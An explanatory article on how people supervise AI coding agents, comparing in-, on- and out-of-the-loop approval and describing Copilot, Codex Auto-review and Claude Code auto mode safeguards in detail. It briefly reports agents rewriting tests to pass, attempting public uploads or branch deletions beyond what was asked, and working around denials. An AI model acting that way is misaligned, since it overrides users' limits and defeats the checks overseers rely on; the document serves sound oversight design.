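# Human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop supervision of AI coding tasks

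## What in, on and out of the loop mean

Human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop describe how much a person takes part in an automated system's work. With a human in the loop (HITL), the system waits at a given step for a person's approval. With a human on the loop (HOTL), the system goes ahead without waiting while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop (HOOTL), the system completes the step and nobody has to check it before, during or afterwards. Engineers and military planners developed these distinctions for remotely operated machines and weapons before software developers adopted them.

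Developers need these terms now because of coding agents, AI systems that write code and use tools to do things like run commands or edit files. Earlier programming assistants only suggested code, and nothing happened until a programmer accepted it. An agent can work on a task for hours and may delete a folder or release a faulty program to customers along the way, so somebody has to decide which actions it may take without approval.

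### One bug fix, from request to live system

Suppose an online shop charges customers twice for delivery if they press the "pay" button again while the page is loading. A developer describes the fault to a coding agent and asks for a fix.

The agent starts by reading the files that make up the checkout page. It then runs a command, an instruction that the computer carries out at once, to start the shop's automated tests and reproduce the fault. Commands entered the same way can also erase a folder, install a stranger's software or send a file to a machine abroad. Many developers therefore keep agents in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach.

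After finding the cause, the agent changes four lines. Programmers view such a change as a diff, which shows the lines added and removed. The agent submits its diff in a pull request, which is a request to add the change to the shared codebase. Automated checks run on the pull request, and a colleague may read the diff (code review). If there are no problems, someone merges the change, which adds it to the code the rest of the team works from.

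The change hasn't reached customers yet. Their orders go through production, the live system and data that real users depend on. Production changes only at deployment, when the team or a program acting for it installs the new version on the shop's servers. Some teams use a staged rollout, releasing the change to a small share of customers first and to more only if measurements stay acceptable. Other teams deploy every merge automatically, so the person who approves the merge also approves the release, whether or not they realize it.

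The fix stops new overcharging but doesn't help the people who have already paid twice, so the agent offers to refund them by running a script against the production database. Running the script takes just another command, like the one that started the tests.

### A single test for the three modes

A human is in the loop when a step must wait for a person. A human is on the loop when the step doesn't have to wait, but a person is watching and can stop it while it runs. A human is out of the loop when the step requires no person.

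The Patriot air-defence missile system is a clear example because it has a setting for each of the first two answers. Singh (2025) contrasts them, drawing on the work of John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led a US Army study of the human role in Patriot attacks on friendly forces during the Iraq War. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if the operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator overrides it. The modes differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. Likewise, if the developer is at lunch, the refund script waits under HITL but runs under HOTL.

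HOTL requires enough time for a person to intervene. A staged rollout that takes an afternoon provides that time, but a command that erases a small folder finishes in well under a second, so a developer who sees it scroll past could not have stopped it. A required check after the fact, such as a rule that a colleague reads every merged diff by the next morning, is a borderline case. It fits best as a weak form of HOTL, because the person may be able to undo the step but cannot prevent it. It is not HOOTL, because somebody has to look.

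Some products use an automatic reviewer, a separate AI model that allows or blocks an agent's proposed actions in place of a person. A step that waits for such a model has no human in the loop, because only people count for the test. Even a developer who clicks "approve" forty times an hour without reading is in the loop by this definition. Whether that approval is useful has to be judged from evidence.

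### Modes attach to steps

A team can use more than one mode during the bug fix. GitHub, where many teams keep their code, sells a coding agent called Copilot whose rules mix the modes. A developer who delegates a task to Copilot does not approve each command. GitHub (2025) said the agent works in the background and then requests a review.

The automated checks, which GitHub calls workflows, follow a different rule. GitHub treats the agent like an outside contributor to an open-source project, so workflows do not run on the agent's changes until a person presses a button. GitHub is cautious because workflows may have access to secret keys and to permissions over the code. Until someone approves the run, nobody learns whether the fix passes its tests. In March 2026 GitHub gave administrators a setting that removes the wait, though waiting remains the default (*Optionally skip approval for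 Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026).

Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* says that a human must approve the agent's pull requests before they are merged, and that the developer who assigned the task cannot be the one to approve them. *Review output from Copilot*, from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, limits this rule to projects that require approvals, where the requester's own approval does not count and another reviewer must give one. GitHub's rule therefore does not guarantee a second reviewer in projects that require no approvals.

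Since 1 September 2026, that second reader need not be a person. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that an AI reviewer can submit an approval that counts toward the required number. The option is off until an administrator turns it on, and administrators can limit it to chosen file paths. An online shop could therefore let the AI reviewer approve changes to its help pages while still requiring a colleague to approve changes to the checkout. Approval does not itself merge the change, so if someone has to press the merge button, a human remains in the loop at that point, though they may not have read any of the diff.

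Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, build the same idea into their vocabulary for designers of AI systems in regulated settings. They define a checkpoint as a pause at a fixed place in the work, however confident the agent is, and describe its effect on the agent's autonomy as a change "at that step". A company that advertises "a human in the loop" therefore tells its customers rather little unless it names the step. Safin and Balta also separate the rules about who must authorise an action from whether anyone can undo it. Reversibility (how fully, quickly and cheaply a team can undo a step) and blast radius (how many people, systems and data the step could harm) may be good reasons for choosing a mode, but adding an approval changes neither.

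### From undersea robots to weapons to software

The loop was originally a control loop, in which a machine takes a reading, someone or something decides what to do, the machine acts, and the result shows up in the next reading. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) took up the question of who should decide in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which reviewed how people control remotely operated undersea vehicles, especially their arms and sensors, at different degrees of automation. Later researchers remember the report mainly for a scale of ten levels, which runs from a human who does the whole job to a computer that decides both whether to do it and whether to tell anyone. The distinction that matters here is between level five, where the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves, and level six, where it selects an action and informs the human in time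 to stop it.

Engineers in the same field used the term "supervisory control" for an arrangement in which a machine makes its own decisions for short periods and under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it from a distance and occasionally takes the controls or reprograms it.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan* of May 2009, which looked ahead to the unmanned aircraft of 2047, predicted that humans would increasingly be "on the loop" rather than in it, monitoring the execution of certain decisions. The loop was the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a military model of decision-making. The plan expected that machines would eventually complete it in microseconds or less, too fast for anyone to approve each round. It also called for commanders to set the level of autonomy by type of mission, and in some cases by phase of a mission, with humans able to override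 the system or change the level at any moment.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, defines all three terms. In-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force only on a human command. On-the-loop weapons do so under the oversight of an operator who can override them, and out-of-the-loop weapons do so with no human input or interaction. The report adds a qualification that is also relevant to software: it counts a weapon as fully autonomous even with a human on the loop if the supervision is so limited that the weapon is effectively out of the loop. It cites Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons but held that oversight fails if the operator is a mere rubber stamp.

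Two days after that publication, on 21 November 2012, the US Department of Defense issued its first public policy on autonomy in weapons (Human Rights Watch, 2013). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the policy's categories to the loop terms: semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, human-supervised weapons have one on the loop, and autonomous weapons have the human out of the loop. These categories don't quite match everyday usage, because semi-autonomous weapons include "fire and forget" missiles, which find their own way to a target that a person has picked. The person decides once, before launch, and that decision covers everything the missile does afterwards. A developer who types "fix the delivery fee" and walks away has given much the same kind of authorisation, but it would be odd to say the developer was in the loop when the agent merged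 the code.

By 2019 the vocabulary had spread to AI in general. The ethics guidelines published that year by an expert group of the European Commission list human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and "human-in-command" as ways to secure oversight. They omit human-out-of-the-loop, as one would expect in a list of oversight methods.

### Two uses of "on the loop"

The terms already had conflicting definitions when software developers adopted them. Writing for a military readership in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) used "human-on-the-loop" (HOTL) to mean that the user controls only the planning of the automation. They used "human-in-the-loop" (HITL) to mean that the user has complete control to start or stop it. In the Human Rights Watch definitions, however, the power to stop the machine is the defining feature of a human on the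 loop.

Writers on coding agents are similarly split over "on the loop". Some use it in the Air Force's sense, for watching an agent work and intervening, and others use it for building the checks that the agent works under. Morris (2026) uses the second sense in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*. There, the human on the loop maintains the harness, meaning the specifications, tests, rules and tools that guide and check an agent's work, and responds to bad output by changing the harness instead of correcting the output. The Air Force planners' loop was also a cycle of decisions that lasts an instant, while Morris's is the whole process of producing software, with short cycles of coding and testing nested inside longer ones.

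A developer can do one of these activities without the other. Suppose the agent finishes the delivery-fee fix while the developer is asleep, and merges it because it passes the tests the developer wrote last month. This developer is on the loop in Morris's sense, but nobody could have stopped the merge. Another developer, who watches every command and is ready to stop the agent but has never written a test, is on the loop only in the Air Force's sense. HOTL in the full sense requires a person to monitor the agent, be able to intervene, and set the checks it works under. That is close to the supervisory control of the 1970s, in which the supervisor's duties included both monitoring and reprogramming. A step is HOOTL if only a harness guards it and nobody is watching or due to look at it later, however good the harness is.

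### Feng's five roles and the three modes

The three modes form a coarse scale for describing a product. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a finer scale of five levels, each named after the user's role. It treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very able agent has little autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before each action, and a much weaker one can run alone on simple, well-defined tasks. To illustrate this, the paper's running example keeps the model, tools and request the same and varies only the user's role.

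| User's role | How the work goes | Nearest mode | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and drives the work; the agent helps on request and carries out its own suggestions only after approval | HITL | The user does most of the work, so few steps are the agent's at all |
| Collaborator | User and agent divide the tasks and work in parallel; the user can take over the agent's share at any time | HOTL for the agent's share | No mode describes the user's own share |
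| Consultant | The agent leads but asks for feedback on its plan and at points along the way; the user can pause it and request changes | HITL at the consultations, HOTL between them | The mode changes several times within one task |
| Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it cannot get past an obstacle or needs sign-off on a consequential action | HITL at those steps | Everything in between goes ahead without approval |
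| Observer | The agent never asks; the user can read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch | HOTL or HOOTL | The answer depends on whether anyone is watching |

The approver is the role readers are most likely to misunderstand. A developer who must approve every command before the agent can act is an operator, three levels lower on the scale. An approver in this scheme sees only some of the agent's actions, which in the delivery-fee case might include only the refund script. Users can name some actions in advance that need their approval, but the agent has to identify any other consequential actions itself, and Feng and colleagues list doing so reliably among the open problems.

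The observer level is the hardest to match to one of the three terms. Feng and colleagues give this user no way to offer input or redirect the agent, only a switch that shuts down all its activity. A developer who is watching and ready to use that switch is crudely on the loop, able to halt the refunds by stopping all the agent's work but not to tell it to skip one customer. If nobody reads the logs, the switch is useless in practice, and the arrangement resembles the weapons that Human Rights Watch classed as effectively out of the loop. Safin and Balta adapted the same five levels for their own scheme a year later, but their observer "monitors and can intervene", which is clearly HOTL.

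Every row of the table also has a mismatch, because Feng and colleagues define the user as the human or AI that issues the initial request. When one agent hands a task to another, the first agent is the user and can act as the approver. Such a system would stop for approval at every consequential action without a person seeing any of those actions.

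## The case for human approval before each step

People who favour prior approval want someone to be able to reject an agent's work before it takes effect. The software engineer Addy Osmani, in *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL)*, compares the arrangement to a self-driving car that handles the motorway and asks the driver to take over at difficult junctions. The agent might write the code and have a person read the diff before the merge, or propose a design and wait for approval. If the person objects, the agent revises its work and the person reviews it again.

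Osmani lists four checkpoints: the specification, the code, the test results and the deployment. Choosing them deliberately distinguishes this way of working from "vibe coding", in which the developer accepts whatever the AI produces. Osmani is concerned about work that looks right but isn't, such as code that calls a function that doesn't exist or contains a security hole.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument about all AI agents. They rank systems by how much control people give up. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use and whether to keep going, and at the top it writes and runs new code. Below the top level, developers control the code an agent can reach, so they can, for example, block it from contacting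 outsiders. An agent that runs its own code can open security breaches that nobody foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues find that the risks to people rise with autonomy and see no clear benefit in full autonomy, so they want people to keep the ability to say "no".

Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent, at the top of the scale, as one that can write and run new code beyond predefined constraints. Coding agents routinely write and run new code, but a sandbox or a required approval may be enough to take them out of that category. The argument supports keeping some human control, which a person on the loop with a working off-switch might provide. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) also call for human oversight in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, but they oppose AI that develops its own objectives, which the delivery-fee agent doesn't do.

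Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1980 false alarm as a warning. Computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems. A developer who sees only an agent's own description of a command has no second source to check it against.

### Five checkpoints, from plan to deployment

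A team could put a checkpoint at five places in the delivery-fee fix. The first two rows of the table describe Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The plan row covers its plan mode, and the command row covers its manual mode. The other rows describe GitHub.

| Checkpoint | What the person sees | What approval does | What refusal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | A written proposal, before the agent has edited any source code | The agent starts editing | The agent keeps planning, and the developer tells it what to change |
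| Command | The exact command and a short description, such as "Run the test suite" | The command runs | If the developer gives a reason, the agent carries on with that in mind; if not, it stops |
| Diff | The lines added and removed | The approval counts towards any number the project requires | The agent revises the change, or the reviewer corrects it by hand |
| Merge | The pull request, with its reviews and test results | The change joins the shared codebase | The shared codebase stays as it was |
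| Deployment | A release job waiting to run on a named system, such as production | The job runs and can use that system's secret keys | The job fails and the old version stays live |

A plan is easy to correct because no code depends on it yet, and the developer can edit its text directly. In Claude Code, though, the developer also chooses how later actions will be reviewed when approving the plan. One option lets the developer approve each edit individually, and another has an automatic reviewer check later actions. A developer who approves in a hurry may therefore lose the chance to review those actions as well as the plan.

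At the command checkpoint, Anthropic lets many read-only commands run without approval. For other commands, the developer can choose "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a lasting rule for the project. A rule that allows the test command covers every later test run, including tests the agent hasn't written yet.

Some commands are hard for even a programmer to read. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, describes how Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, gives plain-language explanations of complex commands. In one example, the explanation is that a command will back up a database and leave the original unmodified. This helps developers who would otherwise be guessing, but they can't check the explanation if they can't read the command.

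An agent sometimes changes what the code does and then rewrites a test to match the faulty result, so every test passes. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) therefore advises reviewers to read the test changes in a diff more carefully than the code changes. In the shop's case, a test that now expects two delivery charges would reveal the fault.

The last checkpoint, deployment approval, depends heavily on its settings. A team can name up to six people or groups as reviewers, and GitHub requires only one of them to approve. The team can also prevent whoever started the deployment from approving it. But administrators can deploy without waiting for approval unless the team has disabled that option, as GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* explains.

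### Approving an action is different from reviewing code

The refund script shows why a team may need both action approval and code review. Running the script moves money immediately, and it may never appear in a pull request, so a colleague who reads every diff could miss that it refunds the wrong customers. Code review can also miss a command that deletes a folder outside the project or sends a password file to a stranger. Action approval, in turn, can miss faults in the code itself, so a developer can approve a hundred harmless commands and still end up with a faulty checkout page.

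Sometimes a person has to read code before approving an action. GitHub tells users to inspect Copilot's changes, especially any to workflow files, before clicking the button that runs automated workflows on them. Those files determine what will run, so reviewing them after the tests have finished may be too late.

### Why a person should decide first

The person who approves a step often knows things that nobody told the agent. Suppose the shop's support staff have already refunded forty customers by phone. The script would refund them again, but a colleague who remembers the calls would stop it. Matteo Collina, who chairs the technical steering committee of Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, describes relying on this kind of knowledge in *The Human in the Loop* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026). Collina's first instinct with a new issue is to give it to an AI, but Collina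 reviews every line that ships. With a security fix, that means checking whether the change stops the attack and whether it is the right fix, even if the tests pass.

A team could write more of this knowledge down for the agent, but Osmani expects a gap to remain because a model reviewing code rarely notices a requirement that nobody thought to record. The case for approval also depends on asking the right person, since a reviewer who never heard about the phone calls would approve the script too.

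Approval also makes a person responsible for the result. Osmani's rule is that whoever clicks "merge" owns the change, because a model can't be on call. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* sets a formal version of this rule. An AI agent must not add the "Signed-off-by" line with which contributors legally certify their code. A human must review all the AI-generated code, add the line and take full responsibility. The rule came out of a 2025 meeting of the project's maintainers, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), and the developer who promised to write it down did not commit to enforcing it. A signature doesn't make code correct, but it gives the signer a reason to check it and lets others know whom to ask about it.

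LLVM, a project that makes tools for turning source code into runnable programs, requires "a human in the loop" for a different reason. Its maintainers are short of time, and the requirement protects reviewers from work that the contributor should have done. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* reported a rise in nuisance contributions during 2025. Contributors must now read everything an AI wrote for them before asking anyone else to review it, and agents may not act in the project's online spaces without human approval. LLVM has made one exception, for a bot that maintains certain build files.

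Collina's practice and LLVM's rule are strict, but they apply to what a developer ships or sends to other people. Neither requires the developer to approve every command the agent runs.

Reading code also helps a team change it later. Storey (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, uses the term "cognitive debt" for what builds up when developers work fast and lose track of what their program does and why. In a course Storey taught, one student team found after seven or eight weeks that even simple changes broke something unexpected. The students blamed messy code, but Storey found that nobody on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. To prevent this, Storey suggests that teams might require at least one person to fully understand each AI-generated change before it ships.

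One student team is weak evidence, and Storey doesn't say that those students used AI. Collina, who has maintained software for more than a decade, similarly regrets contributions that shipped before anyone fully understood them, because their bugs were harder to fix. Glancing at the diff may not help much. In a talk reported by InfoQ (2026), Shevchenko warned that cognitive debt accumulates very quickly when developers only skim AI-written code. This supports reading code but not approving commands, since a developer who approves the test command fifty times learns nothing about the checkout page.

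Finally, a later check, such as reviewing a log, cannot repair an action that nobody can undo. The Australian Signals Directorate, or ASD (2026), described a case from outside software development in which an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's task. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it.

In their joint guidance, ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber-security agencies call for a human to approve actions that are high-impact or difficult to reverse. Their examples, according to TechInformed, are system resets and the deletion of critical records. They also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. According to CyberScoop, the agencies say the system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. This avoids a difficulty with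 the "approver" role described by Feng and colleagues, in which the agent must recognise many of the consequential actions itself.

### Agents work faster than people can check

The main objection is speed. Osmani explains that code review used to keep up because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. An agent can now produce a thousand lines in less time than a person takes to read a paragraph. Osmani cites figures from Faros AI, which sells products in this market and tracked 22,000 developers as their teams adopted more AI. Median review time rose by 441.5%, and the number of pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3%. Osmani attributes this to people falling behind rather than deciding to stop reviewing.

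A survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, had less dramatic results. Among respondents who still required manual review of every line of AI code, 38% were spending more time on review than before. Most did not report an increase, but this figure doesn't measure how carefully they read the code.

Each request to approve a command also interrupts someone. The software writer Alex Hudson expects burnout among developers whose agents interrupt them every five minutes. People who approve commands constantly may also stop reading them.

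Supporters of approval reply that checkpoints can be fewer and better placed. Osmani would leave routine tasks to the agent and save human review for architecture, business logic and security-sensitive code. Hudson would keep a person in the loop for changes that affect the architecture or that customers will see. CodeBuddy's default approval rules depend on the action. The agent can read files freely, and one approval to edit files lasts for the session. Commands need approval, which the developer can make permanent, but CodeBuddy requires approval again if a later command of the same kind looks suspicious. IMDA also advises organisations to track how often and how quickly people respond, since very few refusals or very fast answers may indicate rubber-stamping.

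Teams can also reduce the work each check takes. In *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (2026), Osmani asks authors to explain what a change is for, show that it works, state its risk and point the reviewer to the one or two areas that need human judgement. Shevchenko would drop some checks by a second person. In a small team, the owner of a piece of code would notify the other owners, let an AI approve the change and merge it.

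Anyone who gives this reply is no longer arguing that a person should approve every single step. Osmani wrote in January 2026 that human sign-off in teams was not going away. In June, Osmani still wanted a human to own every merge, but wrote that reading every line "is over" and that the human in the loop becomes a human on the loop who samples and audits. Someone also has to decide in advance which steps need a person, and if they class a dangerous step as routine, it will go ahead unchecked. Osmani has AI agents sort incoming pull requests by risk, then spends a few minutes on those they rate as safe and much longer on the rest. If an agent wrongly rates a risky change as safe, Osmani will spend only a few minutes on it.

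Having fewer checkpoints weakens some of the arguments more than others. It barely weakens the case for approving irreversible actions, which never needed many checkpoints. Storey's suggestion covers every AI-generated change, so a team that skips the low-risk ones no longer follows it. Ownership also means less when the person who clicks "merge" hasn't read the code. Collina worries about a culture in which "I didn't review it, the AI wrote it" is an acceptable excuse.

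Anthropic's Claude Code now normally starts new terminal sessions in auto mode, which relies on an automatic reviewer. Anthropic warns that this mode does not replace review on sensitive operations. Sessions still start in manual mode by default for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records.

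## The case for supervising without approving each step

Supporters of supervision agree that people should stay responsible for what an agent does, but don't think they should have to approve every step. They would rather developers focus on the few actions that could do damage, or on the causes of recurring mistakes.

Some therefore focus on the agent's actions. A sandbox limits what the agent can reach, an automatic reviewer decides on requests to go beyond it, and a person sees the exceptions. Others, including Morris, focus on the agent's code and the harness that shapes it. A team may need to do both, because a test of the checkout page can catch a wrong delivery fee that a sandbox can't detect, but it can't stop an agent from sending a password file to a stranger.

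### What Codex can reach and when it must ask

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has two separate settings that control its actions. According to OpenAI, the sandbox mode determines what Codex can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must ask before acting. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists three sandbox modes.

| Sandbox mode | What Codex can do without approval | In the delivery-fee case |
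|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read files | It can study the checkout code but can't change it or run the tests |
| Workspace-write (the default) | Read files, edit those in the project folder and run routine local commands, normally without network access | It can change the four lines and run the tests, but can't reach a production database over the network |
| Full access | Act without sandbox restrictions | It can also run the refund script |

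The approval policy determines what happens when Codex needs to go beyond the sandbox. Under "on-request", Codex prompts the user for approval, while "never" disables those prompts. Combining "never" with workspace-write keeps the agent confined, because it can't reach the production database or request permission to do so. With full access, the same policy leaves neither the sandbox nor the approval prompts in place.

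Codex used to have a stricter policy called "untrusted", which made it ask before running any command that changed something, even inside the sandbox. According to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI retired this policy on 20 August 2026. Developers who want more checkpoints can still choose read-only mode, where every edit needs approval, or write a rule that makes Codex ask before particular commands, such as the one that sends code to the shared codebase.

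A sandbox is software, so it can have faults. Vaughan reports that on Linux and Windows, Codex's sandbox used to allow access to a file location when it couldn't determine whether the rules permitted it. Newer versions block access instead.

### How 10,000 actions pass through Auto-review

Under "on-request", a person traditionally answered each request to leave the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that some of OpenAI's users reacted to the interruptions by switching to full access. A sizable minority of internal users let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox, which permits nearly anything because Python is a general-purpose language. Others approved commands they didn't fully understand.

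Auto-review sends these requests to a second Codex agent instead. Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review by a person or a model. The other 720 needed to cross its boundary, for example to fetch something from the internet or edit a file outside the project.

For each of the 720, the reviewer received a condensed record of the session and the exact action proposed. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this record typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results. It leaves out the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can look up missing facts but rarely does. It weighs what the user wanted, the security policy and the action's likely effects.

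The reviewer approved 713 actions and denied seven. After a denial, the agent receives the reviewer's reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same result by a workaround. It must find a materially safer way or stop and ask. The agent found another way in four of the seven cases and stopped for the user in the other three.

A person approving each action manually would have been interrupted 720 times instead of three. Trębacz and colleagues put the overall reduction at roughly 200-fold and note that the ratios depend on the environment and the sandbox settings. A wider sandbox would send fewer actions to the reviewer without making any action safer. The 713 approvals are also better evidence of convenience than of safety, since a wrongly approved action would look the same in the snapshot as a harmless one.

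OpenAI uses a separate agent whose only job is to decide whether an action should run, because the agent doing the task has been trained to finish it and may treat the need for approval as an obstacle. If the reviewer denies three requests in a row, or ten of the last 50, Codex ends the current turn to prevent the agent from trying indefinitely.

A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which receives the user's approval but can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. The user therefore has less authority than under manual approval, where clicking "yes" is enough.

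Auto-review tends to allow a risky action that the user has explicitly requested, so if the developer replied "yes, refund them" to the agent's offer, the reviewer might well approve the refund script. It could not detect that support staff had already refunded forty customers by phone unless someone had mentioned it in the session or left a record that the reviewer could find.

OpenAI adds other controls when its own staff use Codex (OpenAI, 2026). Administrators restrict staff to the read-only and workspace-write sandboxes. Codex can contact expected websites, but it needs approval for unfamiliar ones and is blocked from some. Logs record what the user asked for, what the agent did and which actions were approved. When security software raises an alert about Codex, another AI agent analyzes the logs for the security team, who decide whether the activity was harmless.

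### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode also leaves most decisions to software, but doesn't require a sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* divides actions into three tiers:

- Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run without review. So do actions that the developer's own rules allow.
- Edits inside the project folder also run without review, because the developer can inspect and reverse them using the project's record of changes.
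- Everything else, including most commands and web requests, goes to an automatic reviewer that Anthropic calls the classifier.

The agent could therefore change the four lines of checkout code without review, but the classifier would check the refund script. Auto mode also suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run any code. Otherwise, a refund script written in Python would skip the classifier if the developer had once allowed all Python commands.

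The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. On a sample of Anthropic employees' real work, this stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The classifier therefore rechecks anything it has flagged, reasoning through the case before it answers. This second stage cut false alarms to 0.4%, but let a few more dangerous actions through.

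Anthropic limits the classifier to the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, because the agent might persuade it to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. It also doesn't see the results of tool calls, which may contain a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has planted in a web page or file to take control of the agent. If such an instruction leads the agent to try to send the shop's passwords to another server, the classifier sees only an attempt that the user never requested. A separate check scans incoming material and warns the agent about suspicious content.

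OpenAI's reviewer, by contrast, can read tool results and the agent's updates, which provide useful context. Without it, Anthropic's classifier may be unable to tell whether an agent trying to cancel a job by number looked the number up or invented it. But in Anthropic's tests, a version that could read everything was worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions. A version that read only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

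Much of the classifier's work is deciding what the user has authorised. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent began deleting branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Auto mode should block this because the request was vague and the deletion was irreversible. To authorise a dangerous action, the user has to name both the action and the thing that makes it dangerous.

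A developer can restrict the agent more easily. If they write "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier should block deployment until they lift the restriction. Anthropic warns that Claude Code can lose such an instruction when it condenses a long conversation, and recommends a permanent rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this, and Claude Code asked the user what to do. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code starts asking for approval again. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action in question, so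 the return to HITL may last only one decision.

Anthropic has changed several parts of the design, and the table compares the original with the late-November version. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still listed auto mode as the default only for Pro, Max and Team plans.

| Feature | Original design | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting mode | Manual approval | Auto mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, with exceptions |
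| Default classifier model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| What the classifier reads | User messages and tool calls | Also the project's instruction file; read-only lookups are left out |
| Repeated denials in a run with no user present | Claude Code ends the run | The blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working |
| Sending code straight to the main branch | Blocked | Allowed, if the codebase's own protections permit it |

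The reading rules apply when Claude Code itself contacts the classifier. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review actions as part of the agent's normal requests to the model. If the server returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies the action.

The last change in the table could matter to the online shop, because auto mode blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved but by default lets it send the same four lines directly to the main branch, the version the team works from. If the shop deploys automatically from that branch, the fix might reach customers before anyone has read it. The team can prevent this by protecting the branch on GitHub or by adding a rule that makes Claude Code ask first.

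### Fixing the code or fixing the harness

Neither Auto-review nor auto mode would detect that an ordinary edit makes the checkout page charge the wrong amount. Morris would have people work on the harness to prevent such mistakes. Morris separates the "why loop", in which people decide what they want and judge whether the software provides it, from the "how loop", which produces the code and tests. People would run the why loop and design the how loop, in which agents would do most of the work.

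Suppose that, a month after fixing the delivery fee, the agent builds a gift-card page with the same fault, so pressing the button twice charges the customer twice. Later it repeats the mistake on a subscription page. A developer in the loop would correct each page, or tell the agent to, which might take ten minutes each time. The agent could still make the same mistake on the next page.

A developer on the loop, in Morris's sense, would try to prevent all errors of this kind. They might write a test that submits every payment twice and fails if the shop charges the customer twice. They could also add a rule to the project's instruction file requiring each payment to carry a unique number, so that the shop recognises a repeat. The next time the agent builds a payment page, the rule may prevent the fault. If it doesn't, the test fails and the agent can correct the code before anyone else sees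 it.

The test gives stronger protection than the rule because an agent can overlook an instruction, but it can't merge through the normal process while a required test is failing. The agent might weaken the test instead, so the team would need to restrict changes to it. Writing the test also takes longer than making one correction, so it isn't worth doing for a mistake that is unlikely to recur. And the test protects only against the error the developer thought of, so a page that charges once but in the wrong currency would still pass.

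Anthropic's Claude Code team similarly updates the agent's instructions or the automated style checks when AI reviewers keep raising the same problem, according to *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, an October 2026 report in the Japanese trade publication @IT.

Morris, writing on Infrastructure as Code, a site about automating computer systems, compares this with an earlier change in software development. Teams once prepared each release by hand. They later built automated systems to test and deliver releases, and their work shifted to improving those systems. Some critics say that AI models are too unreliable for this approach. Morris replies that human engineers are unpredictable too, and that teams have always managed them with a mixture of fixed checks and judgement. That is a fair point, but an agent can repeat a mistake across many more changes before anyone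 notices, so a harness has to catch errors as fast as the agent makes them.

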